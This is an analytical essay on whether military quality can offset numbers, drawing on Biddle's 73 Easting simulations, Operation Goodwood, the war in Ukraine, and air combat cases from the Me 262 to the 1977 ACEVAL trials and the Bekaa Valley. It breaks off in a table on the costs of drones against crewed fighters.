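Without thermal sights, the Americans lost 39 vehicles when the Iraqis had warning of the attack and 16 when they did not. A warning made almost no difference when the Americans had thermal sights, because they could destroy exposed vehicles from beyond the range at which the Iraqis could see them, whether or not anyone was inside. Without the sights, both sides had to fight at close range, where it mattered a great deal whether the Iraqi crews were in their vehicles. This would also explain why the Americans lost almost the same number, 40, in the run where they had neither thermal sights nor control of the air. The Iraqi crews were in their vehicles in both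 cases, either because a warning had brought them back or because they had never had a reason to leave.

The last row shows what American skill contributed. The real cavalry troops advanced in formations about 1,500 metres deep. In the simulation, Biddle spread the attackers over about 30 kilometres, in nine small groups 3 kilometres apart. Each group still destroyed Iraqi vehicles at long range, but too few to avoid heavy return fire when it got closer.

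### Why no fixed multiplier fits

At 73 Easting, 65 American vehicles faced 91 Iraqi ones. Under the square law, the losses in the historical case imply that the Americans had about 32 times the Iraqi kill rate. The losses in the case where the Iraqis made neither mistake imply about 1.1 times the Iraqi rate.

| | Historical case | Both Iraqi mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| American vehicles lost | 2 | 50 |
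| Iraqi vehicles lost | 86 | 30 |
| American kill rate relative to Iraqi, square law | 32 | 1.1 |
| The same edge as combat power | 5.7 | 1.07 |
| American effectiveness relative to Iraqi, linear law | 43 | 0.6 |

The American crews, weapons and tactics were identical in both columns. (The 32 is very rough, because it rests on the loss of two vehicles. If the Americans had lost one, it would be 64.)

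An analyst might give each factor its own multiplier, as Dupuy did, with one for thermal sights, another for prepared positions and so on. In the simplest version, the multipliers apply to losses. Properly dug Iraqi positions alone raised American losses from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5, and a warning alone left losses at about 2. Multiplying these effects predicts about 5 losses when both changes are made, but the two together produced almost 50.

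Multiplying each side's combat power instead of its losses does not solve the problem, because whether the Iraqis had a warning changes which factor matters more. Without a warning, taking away the thermal sights raised American losses from 2 to 16, while better Iraqi positions raised them only to 5. With a warning, the positions mattered more, raising American losses from about 2 to almost 50, compared with 39 when the sights were taken away. If each change multiplied a side's strength by a fixed amount, the warning would apply equally to both comparisons and could not reverse their order. This is true under the square law, the linear law or any other rule by which a relatively weaker force loses more.

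The reversal depends on the difference between 39 and almost 50, which could be partly due to chance. It is harder to attribute the broader pattern to chance, since a warning added no American vehicle losses in one pair of runs, 23 in another and about 45 in a third.

### The critics

*International Security* published Biddle's article and, in 1997, three replies to it. Biddle (1997) answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*.

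Daryl Press, a political scientist, thought either the Coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough on its own. He cited Burqan in Kuwait as evidence for skill, because Marines without advanced equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack there and lost nobody. His evidence for technology was Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi T-72s fired at M1 tanks from very close range and, in his view, could not get through their armour.

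Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending, and defenders have often beaten off clumsy attacks with few losses. The Marines also counterattacked, but against Iraqis who were moving or assembling in the open. Most of the war's close combat consisted of attacks on prepared positions, which normally bring the attacker far heavier losses. When Biddle simulated such an attack without advanced technology, American losses rose sharply even though the Iraqis made both mistakes.

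He answered that the Iraqis at Wadi Al Batin were as unskilled as those elsewhere. At least 76 T-72s, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored between 4 and 11 hits. They still destroyed four M1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. A competent defender tries to get such shots, and about 70 per cent of German hits on American-built Sherman tanks in the Second World War were to the side or rear. VII Corps also sent about as many thinly armoured Bradleys into close combat as M1s, so the Iraqis could have caused heavy losses without damaging any tanks.

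Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Biddle wanted to explain a record low loss rate, while Press wanted to explain a lopsided victory, and he put 1967 in the same category as 1991. An outnumbered force needs only to win, so Press's question is closer to the one in this report. Skill alone may well have been enough to win in 1991, as it had been for the Israelis in 1967. The case for technology alone is weaker, because in the simulation skilled Americans with every technical advantage lost more vehicles than they destroyed when the Iraqis fought well.

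Thomas Keaney, who co-wrote the summary report of the Air Power Survey, credited the bombing. He argued that it had left Iraqi soldiers across the theatre unwilling or unable to respond, and that 73 Easting was one of the few places where they had massed for a proper defence. Biddle answered that the Guard had responded, and that the battle involved only about 100 of the at least 1,200 armoured vehicles in the force blocking VII Corps. The corps' other fights against that force had gone the same way.

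Keaney also argued that if the cavalry had lost at 73 Easting, the American forces behind it would have overrun the Iraqi brigade anyway. Biddle dismissed this because his subject was casualties, and he doubted that a brigade capable of destroying most of a cavalry force would collapse against the next attacker. Keaney's point still matters for outnumbered forces, though. The three troops could attack a larger force immediately, in a sandstorm, partly because an entire corps was following them. Their victory shows what a small force can do in one engagement, but it doesn't show that a small army could have won the war.

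Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts also emphasized air power, which they said had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" the Iraqi army. Biddle pointed out that this supposedly blind and immobile army had moved roughly five divisions into VII Corps' path after the ground war began. Bombing also could not explain why Iraqi engineers did not know how to dig in a tank. The Iraqis had fought no better against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

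Mahnken and Watts offered a different explanation, situation awareness, meaning how well each side understood what was happening around it. Biddle found the idea too vague to test, and noted that both of their examples, Burqan and the earlier battle at Khafji, began with the Iraqis surprising the Coalition, which won anyway. He accepted that awareness matters and that the idea was compatible with his own. He could have conceded more, since thermal sights and a timely warning are both ways of knowing where the enemy is, and much of what varies in his simulations is which side sees the other first.

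### How far to trust the simulation

The table above is the best evidence that skill and technology multiply each other's effects, but it comes from one computer model of one short battle. Mahnken and Watts complained that Biddle's analysis rested almost entirely on that model. That is unfair, because the simulation takes up only about eight of the article's 40 pages.

Christenson and Zirkle, who built the simulation of the battle that Biddle started from, acknowledged its shortcomings. They had money for only three runs of each case. They had no data for the depleted-uranium shells that the American tanks used, so the simulated tanks fired 477 rounds where the real ones had fired 125. They left out the Iraqi counterattacks because they lacked reliable information about them. The simulation's total losses still closely matched the real ones without any adjustment.

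The main difficulty is that Janus simulates every crew at American standards of skill unless the analyst enters a specific mistake. Even in the historical case, the simulated Iraqis aimed, coordinated their fire and maintained their vehicles far better than the real ones had. The "both mistakes corrected" case therefore represents an Iraqi force with American-quality crews and Iraqi equipment, rather than the real Tawakalna with only those two mistakes corrected. Biddle said so in a footnote and later accused Press of overlooking it.

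The result also depends on how the Iraqis dug in. The US Army ran its own simulations with tanks in ordinary holes that left the turret exposed, instead of ramps that hid the whole vehicle. Its results were much closer to those Biddle got for an Iraqi force that still made one of the two mistakes.

The simulated Americans also kept to their plan and the historical routes in every run, however many vehicles they lost. McMaster told Biddle that he would have planned the attack the same way under the other conditions. But after losing several tanks in the first few minutes, he would presumably have stopped and called for artillery or waited for the division behind him. A figure like 50 is therefore probably too high.

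Christenson and Zirkle also changed two conditions that stay fixed in Biddle's table. In clear weather, the two sides lost vehicles nearly one for one. When the Iraqis also had thermal sights, they destroyed almost two American vehicles for each one they lost, and nearly the whole American force if the Iraqi vehicles faced the right way. Christenson and Zirkle concluded that the American lead in sensors had largely decided the simulated battle, but Biddle suspected that the Iraqis would have done about as badly in 1991 with American equipment. These runs cannot settle the disagreement, because they gave the Iraqis American-quality crews along with the sights.

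The real war suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. Several battles took place in daylight and good visibility, and according to Biddle they were no less one-sided than the others. American aircraft could help in clear weather but not at 73 Easting, which may explain part of the difference from the simulation. Much of the rest is probably because the Iraqi gunners in those battles usually missed even though they could see their targets.

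## Force employment from 1918 to Ukraine: Biddle's general thesis

Biddle explained the Gulf War by arguing that modern weapons make an army's mistakes very damaging if its enemy is skilled enough to exploit them. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he extended the argument to land warfare since the First World War. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts that earlier theories of victory credited either superior numbers, superior technology, or force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses what it has. Biddle thought that analysts had badly neglected force employment, because troops and weapons are easier to count and put into equations.

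Biddle's theory covers conventional land wars over territory. He judges an army by the losses it inflicts and suffers, the ground it takes or holds, and the time it needs. An army can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

### The modern system

By 1914, artillery and machine guns had made it suicidal to move large bodies of men in the open. During 1917 and 1918, the armies on the Western Front worked out how to keep fighting under such fire, and Biddle calls their solution the modern system. Later weapons have mostly extended the range at which exposure is fatal.

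Attackers using the modern system split into small groups that advance from one piece of cover to the next. While one group moves, others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together, because each can deal with threats that would stop the others. For instance, tanks can destroy machine guns that would hold up infantry, but they need infantry to clear anti-tank gunners out of buildings. On a larger scale, attackers hold most of the front thinly and mass their forces in one sector.

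Defenders also disperse and hide. They spread their positions over many kilometres from front to rear, so that an attacker that breaks through the first line meets a second and a third while its artillery falls behind. They keep a large part of the force in reserve because they don't know where the main attack will come. The forward positions have to delay the attacker long enough for the reserves to arrive.

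All this is hard to do. Scattered groups need junior leaders who can act without orders, and some governments are afraid to encourage such independence. Defence in depth means giving up ground, at least temporarily. Conscripts who serve only a short time may never learn the necessary skills.

Better weapons have less effect on an army that uses the modern system, so they widen its advantage over an army that doesn't. Suppose a gun hits troops in the open ten times as often as troops under cover, and a new model is ten times deadlier against troops in the open but no better against troops under cover. An army that stays under cover would lose men at a tenth of an exposed army's rate against the old gun, and at a hundredth of that army's rate against the new one. Its quality multiplier, measured in losses, would rise from 10 to 100 even though the army itself had not improved.

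The theory's predictions for each pairing are roughly as follows, where "skilled" means that an army has mastered the modern system.

| Attacker | Defender | Expected result | Effect of greater numbers or better weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Skilled | Slow, limited gains | Moderate, and not much greater than in 1918 |
| Skilled | Unskilled | Breakthrough with few losses | Better weapons make the result more one-sided |
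| Unskilled | Skilled | Failure with heavy losses | Extra attackers are mostly extra targets |
| Unskilled | Unskilled | Heavy losses for both | Large, since neither side can avoid the other's fire |

Applied to Lanchester's question, Biddle's thesis implies that numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on whether the larger army can keep its troops alive long enough to use them.

### The German offensive of March 1918

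Biddle chose two battles in which force employment favored a different outcome than numbers and technology did. In the first, Operation Michael, the Germans attacked the British near the Somme on 21 March 1918 with very few tanks and only a limited numerical advantage. Three years of failed offensives suggested that the defenders would hold.

The Germans broke through and advanced about 60 kilometres in two weeks. Their assault troops used the new methods, while the British defence was shallow and had few reserves close behind it. Thick fog on the first morning also helped, though Biddle did not think that fog or German numbers could explain the result. Each side lost roughly a quarter of a million men, and the Germans never turned the breakthrough into a decisive victory. Michael is therefore good evidence that skilled attackers could take ground without great material superiority, though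 they suffered heavy losses.

### Operation Goodwood, July 1944

The second battle reverses the conditions. On 18 July 1944 the British attacked south from a small bridgehead near Caen in Normandy, into the best tank country in the region. General Dempsey, who commanded the British Second Army, hoped to reach Falaise, 35 kilometres away, or even Argentan, 20 kilometres further on. (Historians still argue over whether his superior, Montgomery, wanted a breakthrough or only to draw German tanks away from the Americans.)

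These figures come from *Breakthroughs* (Posen, Heginbotham and colleagues, 2009), a set of case studies of armoured offensives. The battalion counts are adjusted for how far below full strength the battalions were.

| | British and Canadian | German | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 160,000 | 70,000 | 2.3 |
| Tanks and assault guns | 1,300 | 270 to 380 | 3.4 to 4.8 |
| Field guns | 720 | 197 | 3.7 |
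| Infantry and tank battalions engaged, first day | 46 | 21 | 2.2 |
| Artillery shells fired, first day | 80,000 | 4,500 | 18 |
| Aircraft used, first day | 4,500 | about 100 | 45 |

The attack began with two hours of bombing, in which Allied aircraft dropped about 7,000 tons and knocked out 53 of the 110 German tanks and assault guns in the target area. The infantry there lost perhaps a fifth of its men. Many of the survivors were too dazed to fight, and the first British tanks drove several kilometres almost unopposed.

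The shock lasted about two hours. At half past nine, the leading armoured division passed the village of Cagny without drawing fire. By half past ten the defenders had recovered, and they held the village against the next division until evening.

The German defences were about 12 kilometres deep, but British intelligence had expected them to end about 8 kilometres from the start line. A screen of infantry held the nearest villages, with a panzer division in battalion-sized strongpoints behind it, followed by a line of 78 high-velocity 88 mm guns, most of them on a ridge overlooking the British route. A second panzer division waited in reserve, with part of a third behind it. The villages stood one or two kilometres apart, so the guns in each could cover the ground around its neighbours.

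The Germans confirmed the time and place of the attack only about 30 hours beforehand, from aerial photographs and other signs, and conceived the layered defence on 17 July. They had not spent weeks fortifying this ground and had no mines in place. The benefit came from where they put their troops and guns, which they could rearrange in a day.

### Why the British numbers did not break through

The British could not get most of their force into the fight. Three armoured divisions had to cross the river Orne one after another and then pass through an unmapped British minefield along three lanes, each wide enough for one tank. For the first 6 kilometres beyond the minefield, the ground had room for only one armoured brigade at a time. The third division tried to move up between the other two and found a gap of less than 800 metres. The third division lost 6 tanks that day, while the leading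 division lost 126, about half of its tanks.

The tanks that reached the ridge also fought without support. The corps commander had sent the leading division's infantry brigade to clear two villages, over the division commander's protests, and the brigade did not finish until 2:45 p.m. By mid-morning the tanks had outrun most of their artillery, which did not get back into range until night. Within the first two hours, the Germans destroyed the armoured force's only vehicle with a radio that could reach the aircraft overhead. The tanks attacked the ridge at about 11 a.m., at 2:30 p.m. and at 5 p.m., and failed each time.

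On the second day, the British attacked with infantry, tanks and artillery together. The leading division took all its objectives, including a village it captured by switching one tank regiment to a flank attack. Losses were lower, but the advance was slow. Comparing the two days provides useful evidence for Biddle, since the troops and weapons were largely the same. But some of the Germans were withdrawing by the second day, which probably made the attack easier. On the third day, a Canadian infantry division attacked the western part of the ridge with tank support and suffered very heavily, even though it used more conventional methods.

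Over the three days, the British and Canadians lost about 400 tanks and 5,000 men for an advance of about 10 kilometres. The Germans lost about 110 tanks and, very roughly, 4,000 men, of whom 2,500 were prisoners. ("Lost" here means out of action for at least a day. About two-thirds of such tanks were repairable.)

These losses don't show that the British were close to defeat. They lost about 31 per cent of their tanks and 3 per cent of their men, while the Germans lost 29 to 41 per cent of their tanks and nearly 6 per cent of their men. If both sides had kept losing men at these rates, the German army would have run out first. The outnumbered Germans succeeded because the British stopped attacking and because the Germans needed only to hold ground.

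The loss ratio also depends on which German weapons one counts. Excluding losses to bombing, the British lost more than 6 tanks for each German tank, but only about 3 for each German tank or anti-tank gun. The British had about 2.4 tanks for each German tank or anti-tank gun, so a loss ratio of 3 to 1 was better than the Germans needed to win a fight to the finish. Including the German tanks destroyed by bombing lowers the ratio to about 2.2 to 1, slightly worse than they needed.

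Posen and colleagues write that one could argue Goodwood comes close to proving that material superiority is not enough against a competent opponent, but one could also argue that the ground doomed the attack. They doubt that material superiority alone would have brought success even on better ground. They think a second wave of bombing on the ridge that afternoon, with better radio contact, might have produced a limited breakthrough. The Germans also had better tanks and anti-tank guns, so Goodwood does not separate skill from technology as cleanly as Biddle would like. It is stronger evidence against relying on numbers, since no army, however skilled, could have used the tanks queued behind a minefield.

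### Statistical tests

Biddle also used data on many wars and battles, because two well-chosen battles cannot establish a general theory. He reported that the usual measures of national strength, such as economic output, population, military spending and number of troops, predict the winner no better than a coin flip. He concluded that his theory fits the historical record better than theories based on numbers or technology alone.

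By contrast, *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) finds that relative military capability is a more powerful and consistent predictor of victory in wars between states than wealth or democracy. It also finds that the supposed advantage of democracies depends on whether Israel is classified as a Western democracy.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The best of three predictors can still be fairly weak. More importantly, the 2013 study is about wars, while Biddle's theory is about operations within them. The larger side in a long war can lose several battles, learn from them and replace its losses, so a small army that wins its first battles may still lose the war.

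Testing the theory itself is harder because the standard battle databases don't record how well each army used cover, depth and reserves, but analysts can look for indirect signs. If Biddle is right, for example, the gap between the most and least one-sided battles should have widened as weapons became deadlier, while battles between two skilled armies should have changed little. But a widening gap could also mean that rich armies have pulled further ahead in technology, and rich countries also tend to have better-educated soldiers.

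The alternative is to score force employment directly, a problem that Grauer and Horowitz (2012) took up in *What Determines Military Victory? Testing the Modern System*. As with Dupuy's scores, whoever assigns these usually knows who won, and can easily judge a defence to have been shallow because the army collapsed.

According to a 2005 review of *Military Power*, force employment matters as much in Biddle's theory as numbers and technology do. Biddle himself made a stronger claim, that it mattered more than either in the twentieth century. His own account makes that ranking hard to defend. If skill determines how much damage a weapon does, the result can't be split into one share for skill and another for the weapon, as the 73 Easting simulations illustrated.

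### Ukraine, 2022 to 2025

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of the theory since Biddle published it. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1, according to the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute. The Russians advanced in long columns along the roads, often with tanks and infantry poorly coordinated, and withdrew from the area by early April. If everyone had fought at once at odds of 12 to 1, the square law would have required each Ukrainian to kill at 144 times the rate of each Russian to match them, but most of the Russians were stuck in the columns and could not fight.

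In September 2022, Ukraine attacked a thinly held part of the Russian line near Kharkiv and recaptured thousands of square kilometres in less than two weeks. In June 2023 it attacked in the south, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov. By then the Russians had built several lines of trenches there behind deep minefields, with reserves to the rear. Ukraine's new brigades had Western tanks but only a few months' training, and in five months they advanced less than 20 kilometres.

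Biddle emphasized this contrast in *Back in the Trenches* (2023), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The two armies had much the same technology in both offensives, so technology could not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. He also argued that tank losses in Ukraine were not unusually heavy by the standards of the World Wars, citing Goodwood as one comparison. In his view, drones and precision weapons had made exposure more dangerous, as weapons had been doing for a century, and armies were responding with more dispersion and better cover.

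His argument from Kharkiv is good, but it covers a period before small attack drones dominated the front. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, argued in early 2024 that cheap unmanned systems were changing the nature of the war. Both sides were soon building them by the million. A drone costing a few hundred dollars could follow a single soldier or destroy a tank, and by the end of 2025 drones endangered vehicles moving 15 kilometres or more behind the front. Ukrainian officials attributed most Russian casualties to drones.

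(Such figures may be too high, because a drone films its own strike and an artillery shell does not. Ukraine was also short of shells for much of this period, which increased the share of the work left to drones.)

If this reading is correct, the modern system itself has become less effective. An attacker needs to concentrate its forces somewhere, and a defender needs to move its reserves. Constant observation from the air makes both much harder, however skilled the troops are. Cheap, expendable units also change the effect of numbers, since an army can afford to lose several drones for each vehicle it destroys.

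Estimates of losses do not settle the disagreement. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, put Russian casualties since the invasion at nearly 1.2 million, including up to 325,000 killed. Its estimate for Ukraine was 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 killed. The casualty totals give a loss exchange ratio of between 2.0 and 2.4 in Ukraine's favour. They are very uncertain, because both governments conceal their losses and the totals may count a soldier each time he is wounded. Russia also did most of the attacking after 2023, so the ratio reflects Ukraine's advantage in defending as well as any difference in quality.

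The force ratio in Ukraine is also unclear. In January 2025 President Zelensky said that Ukraine had 880,000 troops and Russia had 600,000 in Ukraine, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 in Ukraine's favor. But he said that Ukraine's troops had to protect the whole country, while Russia could concentrate its forces and outnumber them in particular sectors.

The Center also reported that Russia's main offensives had advanced by an average of only 15 to 70 metres a day. Biddle's theory predicts slow progress against a deep, well-hidden defence, but so does the view that drones have made concentration impossible. An attack on a shallow position by well-trained troops with good protection against drones would distinguish between the two. Biddle accepted in 2004 that a weapon able to find and destroy targets regardless of cover would overturn his theory. By the end of 2025, drones had come closer to this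 than any earlier weapon, though jamming, bad weather, nets and buildings still defeated many of them. If the theory's supporters counted every new way of hiding as part of the modern system, no battle could contradict it.

### An edge that depends on the opponent

On Biddle's account, a quality multiplier measured against one opponent can't safely be applied to another. A skilled army gains most of its advantage by exploiting the enemy's errors, so the advantage shrinks when the enemy makes fewer. This would help explain why Dupuy's method rated German divisions in the Second World War at about 1.2 against the Americans and nearly 3 against the Soviets.

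The size of the edge can also change quickly between the same two sides. A week after Goodwood began, the Americans attacked further west in Operation Cobra and broke through, again after heavy bombing. Posen and colleagues attribute part of the American success to several uncharacteristic mistakes by the German commander. Most of the German armour was also still further east, facing the British. An analyst who applied a measure of German quality from Goodwood to Cobra would have expected the German line to hold.

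Russia learned during the war in Ukraine. Its army collapsed near Kharkiv in September 2022 but had a deep defence in the south by June 2023, so Ukraine's edge in the first offensive did not predict how the second would go.

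## Better aircraft against more aircraft: 1944, 1977 and 1982

Lanchester expected the square law to fit air combat better than any other kind of fighting. Air forces have also measured the value of numbers more directly than armies have, in mock battles where instruments recorded every shot.

### The Me 262 and odds of 3 to 1

Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, entered combat in 1944. It was roughly 160 km/h faster than the P-51 Mustang, the propeller-driven fighter that escorted American bombers over Germany. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) use the pair as an example in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study for the RAND Corporation. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, they give the jet a lethality advantage of roughly 9 to 1. Under the square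 law, a 3-to-1 advantage in numbers cancels a 9-to-1 advantage in lethality. Heitzenrater and colleagues also suggest that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest lethality advantage any side can get against a sophisticated opponent.

The calculation works only if the 9 is a ratio of kill rates. ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 advanced jets that kill nine enemies for each jet lost, and says 950 simpler drones would beat them. But at that loss exchange ratio, the jets would destroy all 950 drones and lose about 106 jets. If each jet instead kills at 9 times the rate of each drone, the exchange ratio starts at only 2.8 to 1, and the drones win with about 300 left.

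An edge of 9 taken from combat records would need to be corrected for the odds. If the jets shot down nine Mustangs for each loss while outnumbered 3 to 1, each jet's kill rate was 27 times a Mustang's, and the Mustangs would need odds of 5.2 to 1 to cancel that edge.

Pilots' claims can also inflate such ratios. In *Trends in Air to Air Combat* (2015), Stillion compares claims with actual losses in Korea between December 1950 and July 1951. American F-86 pilots claimed 45 Soviet-flown MiG-15s but shot down 19, while the Soviet pilots claimed 37 F-86s but shot down 14. Going by its own claims and losses, each side would have thought it was clearly winning. If German claims were exaggerated by as much as the American ones, a claimed ratio of 9 would really be about 4, and being outnumbered 2 to 1 would cancel that advantage.

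The odds in the air were often far worse than 3 to 1. On 18 March 1945, by the usual count, 37 Me 262s attacked a raid of about 1,200 bombers and 630 escort fighters. That is 17 escorts per jet, so by the square law each jet would have needed about 290 times an escort's kill rate to break even in a fight to the finish. The jets still shot down about a dozen bombers and lost only three aircraft, because they were fast enough to attack and leave before most of the escorts could fire.

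The Me 262s were much easier to catch near the ground. They had to slow down to land and were slow to pick up speed after take-off, so Allied fighters waited near the airfields. Germany was also short of fuel and trained pilots, and the jets' engines wore out after perhaps 10 to 25 hours. Germany built more than 1,400 Me 262s but never had more than a small fraction of them in action at once, so their failure is weak evidence for the square law.

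### The trials of 1977

By the mid-1970s the United States was buying two expensive new fighters, the Navy's F-14 and the Air Force's F-15. Pentagon analysts agreed that either was better than a Soviet MiG-21, but nobody knew whether it was worth two, three or four of them. *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off* (Fino, 2017) describes two trials meant to help answer that. The Air Intercept Missile Evaluation (AIMVAL) compared designs for a short-range missile, and the Air Combat Evaluation (ACEVAL) varied the number of aircraft on each side. Together, the trials involved nearly 5,900 flights over the Nevada desert in 1977 and cost $150 million.

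Blue pilots in F-14s and F-15s fought Red pilots in F-5Es, small and much cheaper fighters that stood in for the MiG-21. Instruments tracked each aircraft and each simulated shot, a computer estimated whether the shot would have destroyed its target, and observers on the ground told the pilots who were counted as shot down to drop out. The ACEVAL fights ranged from one against one to four against four. Some were uneven, but neither side ever outnumbered the other by more than two to one. The organizers also varied which side had help from ground controllers at the start.

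Several rules probably worked against the more expensive aircraft:

- The instruments covered an area only about 30 miles across, so Blue pilots had to identify a target by sight before firing. That removed most of the value of their long-range radar and their medium-range missile, the Sparrow.
- The F-5s carried a simulated heat-seeking missile that could hit an aircraft from the front as well as from behind. It represented what the Soviets might have by 1985.
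- The Air Force and the Navy could not agree on how vulnerable their new fighters were, so the computer treated both as F-4s, the older aircraft they were replacing.

One analyst summed up ACEVAL by saying that the exchange ratio got closer to one as the number of fighters in an engagement grew. In a forum post, *The (rigged?) ACEVAL/AIMEVAL air combat evaluations 1975 -1978*, overscan (PaulMM) reports an official conclusion that an outnumbered Blue side could expect an exchange ratio of 2 to 1 at best. He also reports that Navy crews claimed to have reached 6 to 1 before the organizers changed the rules. He cites no source for either figure. If the 2 to 1 figure is right and applies to fights in which Blue was outnumbered two to one, both sides were losing the same share of their aircraft. Under the square law, that means each Blue aircraft had 4 times the F-5's kill rate.

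### Why the advantage shrank

The square law does not predict this result, because doubling both sides leaves the ratio of their numbers unchanged. If chance decides who gets the next kill, larger fights between equal numbers should favour the better aircraft more. Suppose an F-15 has 5 times the kill rate of an F-5. In fights to the finish, F-15s then shoot down 5 F-5s for each F-15 lost in one-against-one fights, 5.8 in two-against-two and 7.0 in four-against-four. This exchange ratio rises because the F-15s usually get the first kill and then outnumber the enemy. In ACEVAL it fell towards one, so the F-15's edge in kill rate must have shrunk as more aircraft joined the fight.

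The likely reason is that pilots lost track of who was where. In a study of 112 aircraft shot down in air combat in the later years of the Vietnam War, 60 per cent of the crews on both sides apparently never knew they were under attack, and another 21 per cent noticed too late to do much about it. A pilot can keep a single opponent in sight, but against four he has to choose which to watch, and the others can shoot him down from aircraft of almost any quality.

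Suppose the F-15s win 5 to 1 in kills where the victim saw the attacker, but 1 to 1 in the rest. If the attacker is unseen in half of all kills, the overall exchange ratio falls to 2 to 1. If that share is four-fifths, as in Vietnam, the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1.

Pilots also had to decide who would shoot at whom, which they called sorting. Early in ACEVAL, four F-15s needed more than 100 radio messages to divide up their targets. Analysts later examined about 140 of the trials' four-against-four fights, including practice runs, and found none with perfect sorting.

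In the most famous of these fights, a practice run nicknamed the Towering Inferno, the F-15s at first left two of the four F-5s untargeted, and those two quickly shot down two F-15s. Near the end, the last F-15 and the last F-5 fired at each other at almost the same moment, and both missiles hit. All eight aircraft were "dead" after 1 minute and 52 seconds. The F-5s' missiles could hit from any direction, so the F-15s' better turning and acceleration no longer kept them safe when they were in front of an F-5.

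### The dispute over what the trials showed

Pentagon critics known as the Reformers took ACEVAL as an argument for numbers. The Air Force could buy four F-5s for the price of one F-15, and the F-5 needed less maintenance, so it could fly more often. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tactical Fighter Development* describes the same school of thought, which in 1981 held that only simple aircraft could fly often enough. Reporters took up the argument, and the *Chicago Tribune* wrote that the F-5 had fought the new fighters to "all but a draw".

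The Reformers were right that numbers had mattered in the trials, but they used trials that stopped at 2 to 1 to predict fights at 4 to 1. At 4 to 1, an F-15 would need 16 times the F-5's kill rate under the square law. Extrapolating from the trials would suggest that it had much less, but that would apply only to close fights under the trials' rules. The military replied that fighters for a European war also had to work at night and in bad weather, which needed expensive equipment. An internal Pentagon report of 1981 called the two trials "badly flawed", and the commander of the Blue force thought it had probably been impossible to measure the effect of numbers.

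According to one of the trials' analysts, numbers and other measurable conditions accounted for only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and human factors had more than five times the effect of force ratio. But the trials never went beyond 2 to 1, and numbers would have accounted for more of the variation if they had included fights at 10 to 1.

The Air Force decided to avoid close fights where it could, and sped up work on a longer-range missile, the AMRAAM. From 1981 it tested the missile in about 10,000 simulator flights. Better equipment raised the Blue side's exchange ratio overall, but the most important influence on a single fight was how well the pilots understood where everyone was and what they would do next.

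A later experiment came close to isolating that influence. In 1993 and 1994, the Air Force fitted 20 F-15s with a data link that showed each pilot the positions of friends and enemies and the targets his companions had chosen. These aircraft achieved exchange ratios of 4 to 1 or better against other F-15s, in fights of up to 8 against 18. At 8 against 18, the smaller side needs a ratio of 2.25 to 1 to lose no larger a share of its aircraft than the other side.

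### The Bekaa Valley, June 1982

On 9 June 1982, three days after invading Lebanon, Israel attacked the Syrian anti-aircraft missiles in the Bekaa Valley. Israeli drones had already located the batteries. During the attack, other drones imitated attacking aircraft, so the Syrians switched on their radars, whose signals Israeli missiles could home in on. Within a few hours Israel had destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries, by the usual count. Syria sent up about 100 fighters, and Israel had roughly as many in the air.

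By the end of the month Syria had lost between 80 and 90 aircraft in air combat. Israel reported losing none that way, though ground fire brought down a few of its aircraft. The Syrian figure rests mainly on Israeli claims, but even if Israel had exaggerated as much as the Americans did in Korea, Syria would have lost about 35.

Israeli radar aircraft could detect Syrian fighters soon after take-off, and controllers directed Israeli pilots towards them. Israel also jammed the radio links between the Syrian pilots and their controllers on the ground. Syrian pilots had trained to rely on those controllers to find the enemy, so many of them had little idea where the Israeli aircraft were. Israeli F-16 pilots, who scored about half the kills, reported that 60 per cent of the aircraft they hit with missiles had not reacted before impact.

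The square law assumes that each extra aircraft adds another shooter. Suppose only a fraction s of the larger side's pilots can find a target at any moment. A force facing N times its own numbers then needs an edge of s × N² instead of N². At 3 to 1, the required edge drops from 9 to 0.9 if only a tenth of the enemy can find a target, so the outnumbered side could win with slightly worse aircraft. If none of them can, extra aircraft only give the other side more to shoot at, until it runs out of missiles. (An F-15 carried eight.)

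The Syrian pilots all depended on the same few controllers and radio links, so sending up another hundred fighters would not have helped much while Israel could jam those links. Poor sight would have been less of a handicap if each pilot had lost his way independently of the others, because a larger force would then still have had more pilots who found a target.

Warning and jamming were only part of the reason for the 1982 result. The CIA's estimate for air combat in 1973, before Israel had these radar aircraft, was already almost 56 to 1 in Israel's favour. Israeli pilots were much better trained, and in 1982 they also had newer missiles that could hit from the front, whereas most Syrian missiles worked best from behind. The 1982 battle therefore doesn't show how much warning and jamming would help if both sides' pilots were equally good. The 4 to 1 from the data-link experiment is a better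 guide to that, although the experiment involved only one air force.

In Nevada, the F-15 had to come close to opponents who carried modern missiles and could usually find it. Over Lebanon, it could often attack before the enemy pilot knew it was there, so Syria got little benefit from having as many aircraft in the air as Israel.

### The case for cheap aircraft in quantity

Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI strengthens the argument for numbers. An uncrewed aircraft needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force could store it for years like a missile instead of flying it constantly to keep a pilot in practice. ScienceBlog reports their estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

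At that price, the square law favours the drones even if the crewed fighter has the full edge of 9. The table shows how far this depends on the exponent on numbers, n:

| Exponent on numbers (n) | Drones needed to balance one crewed fighter | Cost of those drones, relative to the fighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 3.0 | 0.64 |
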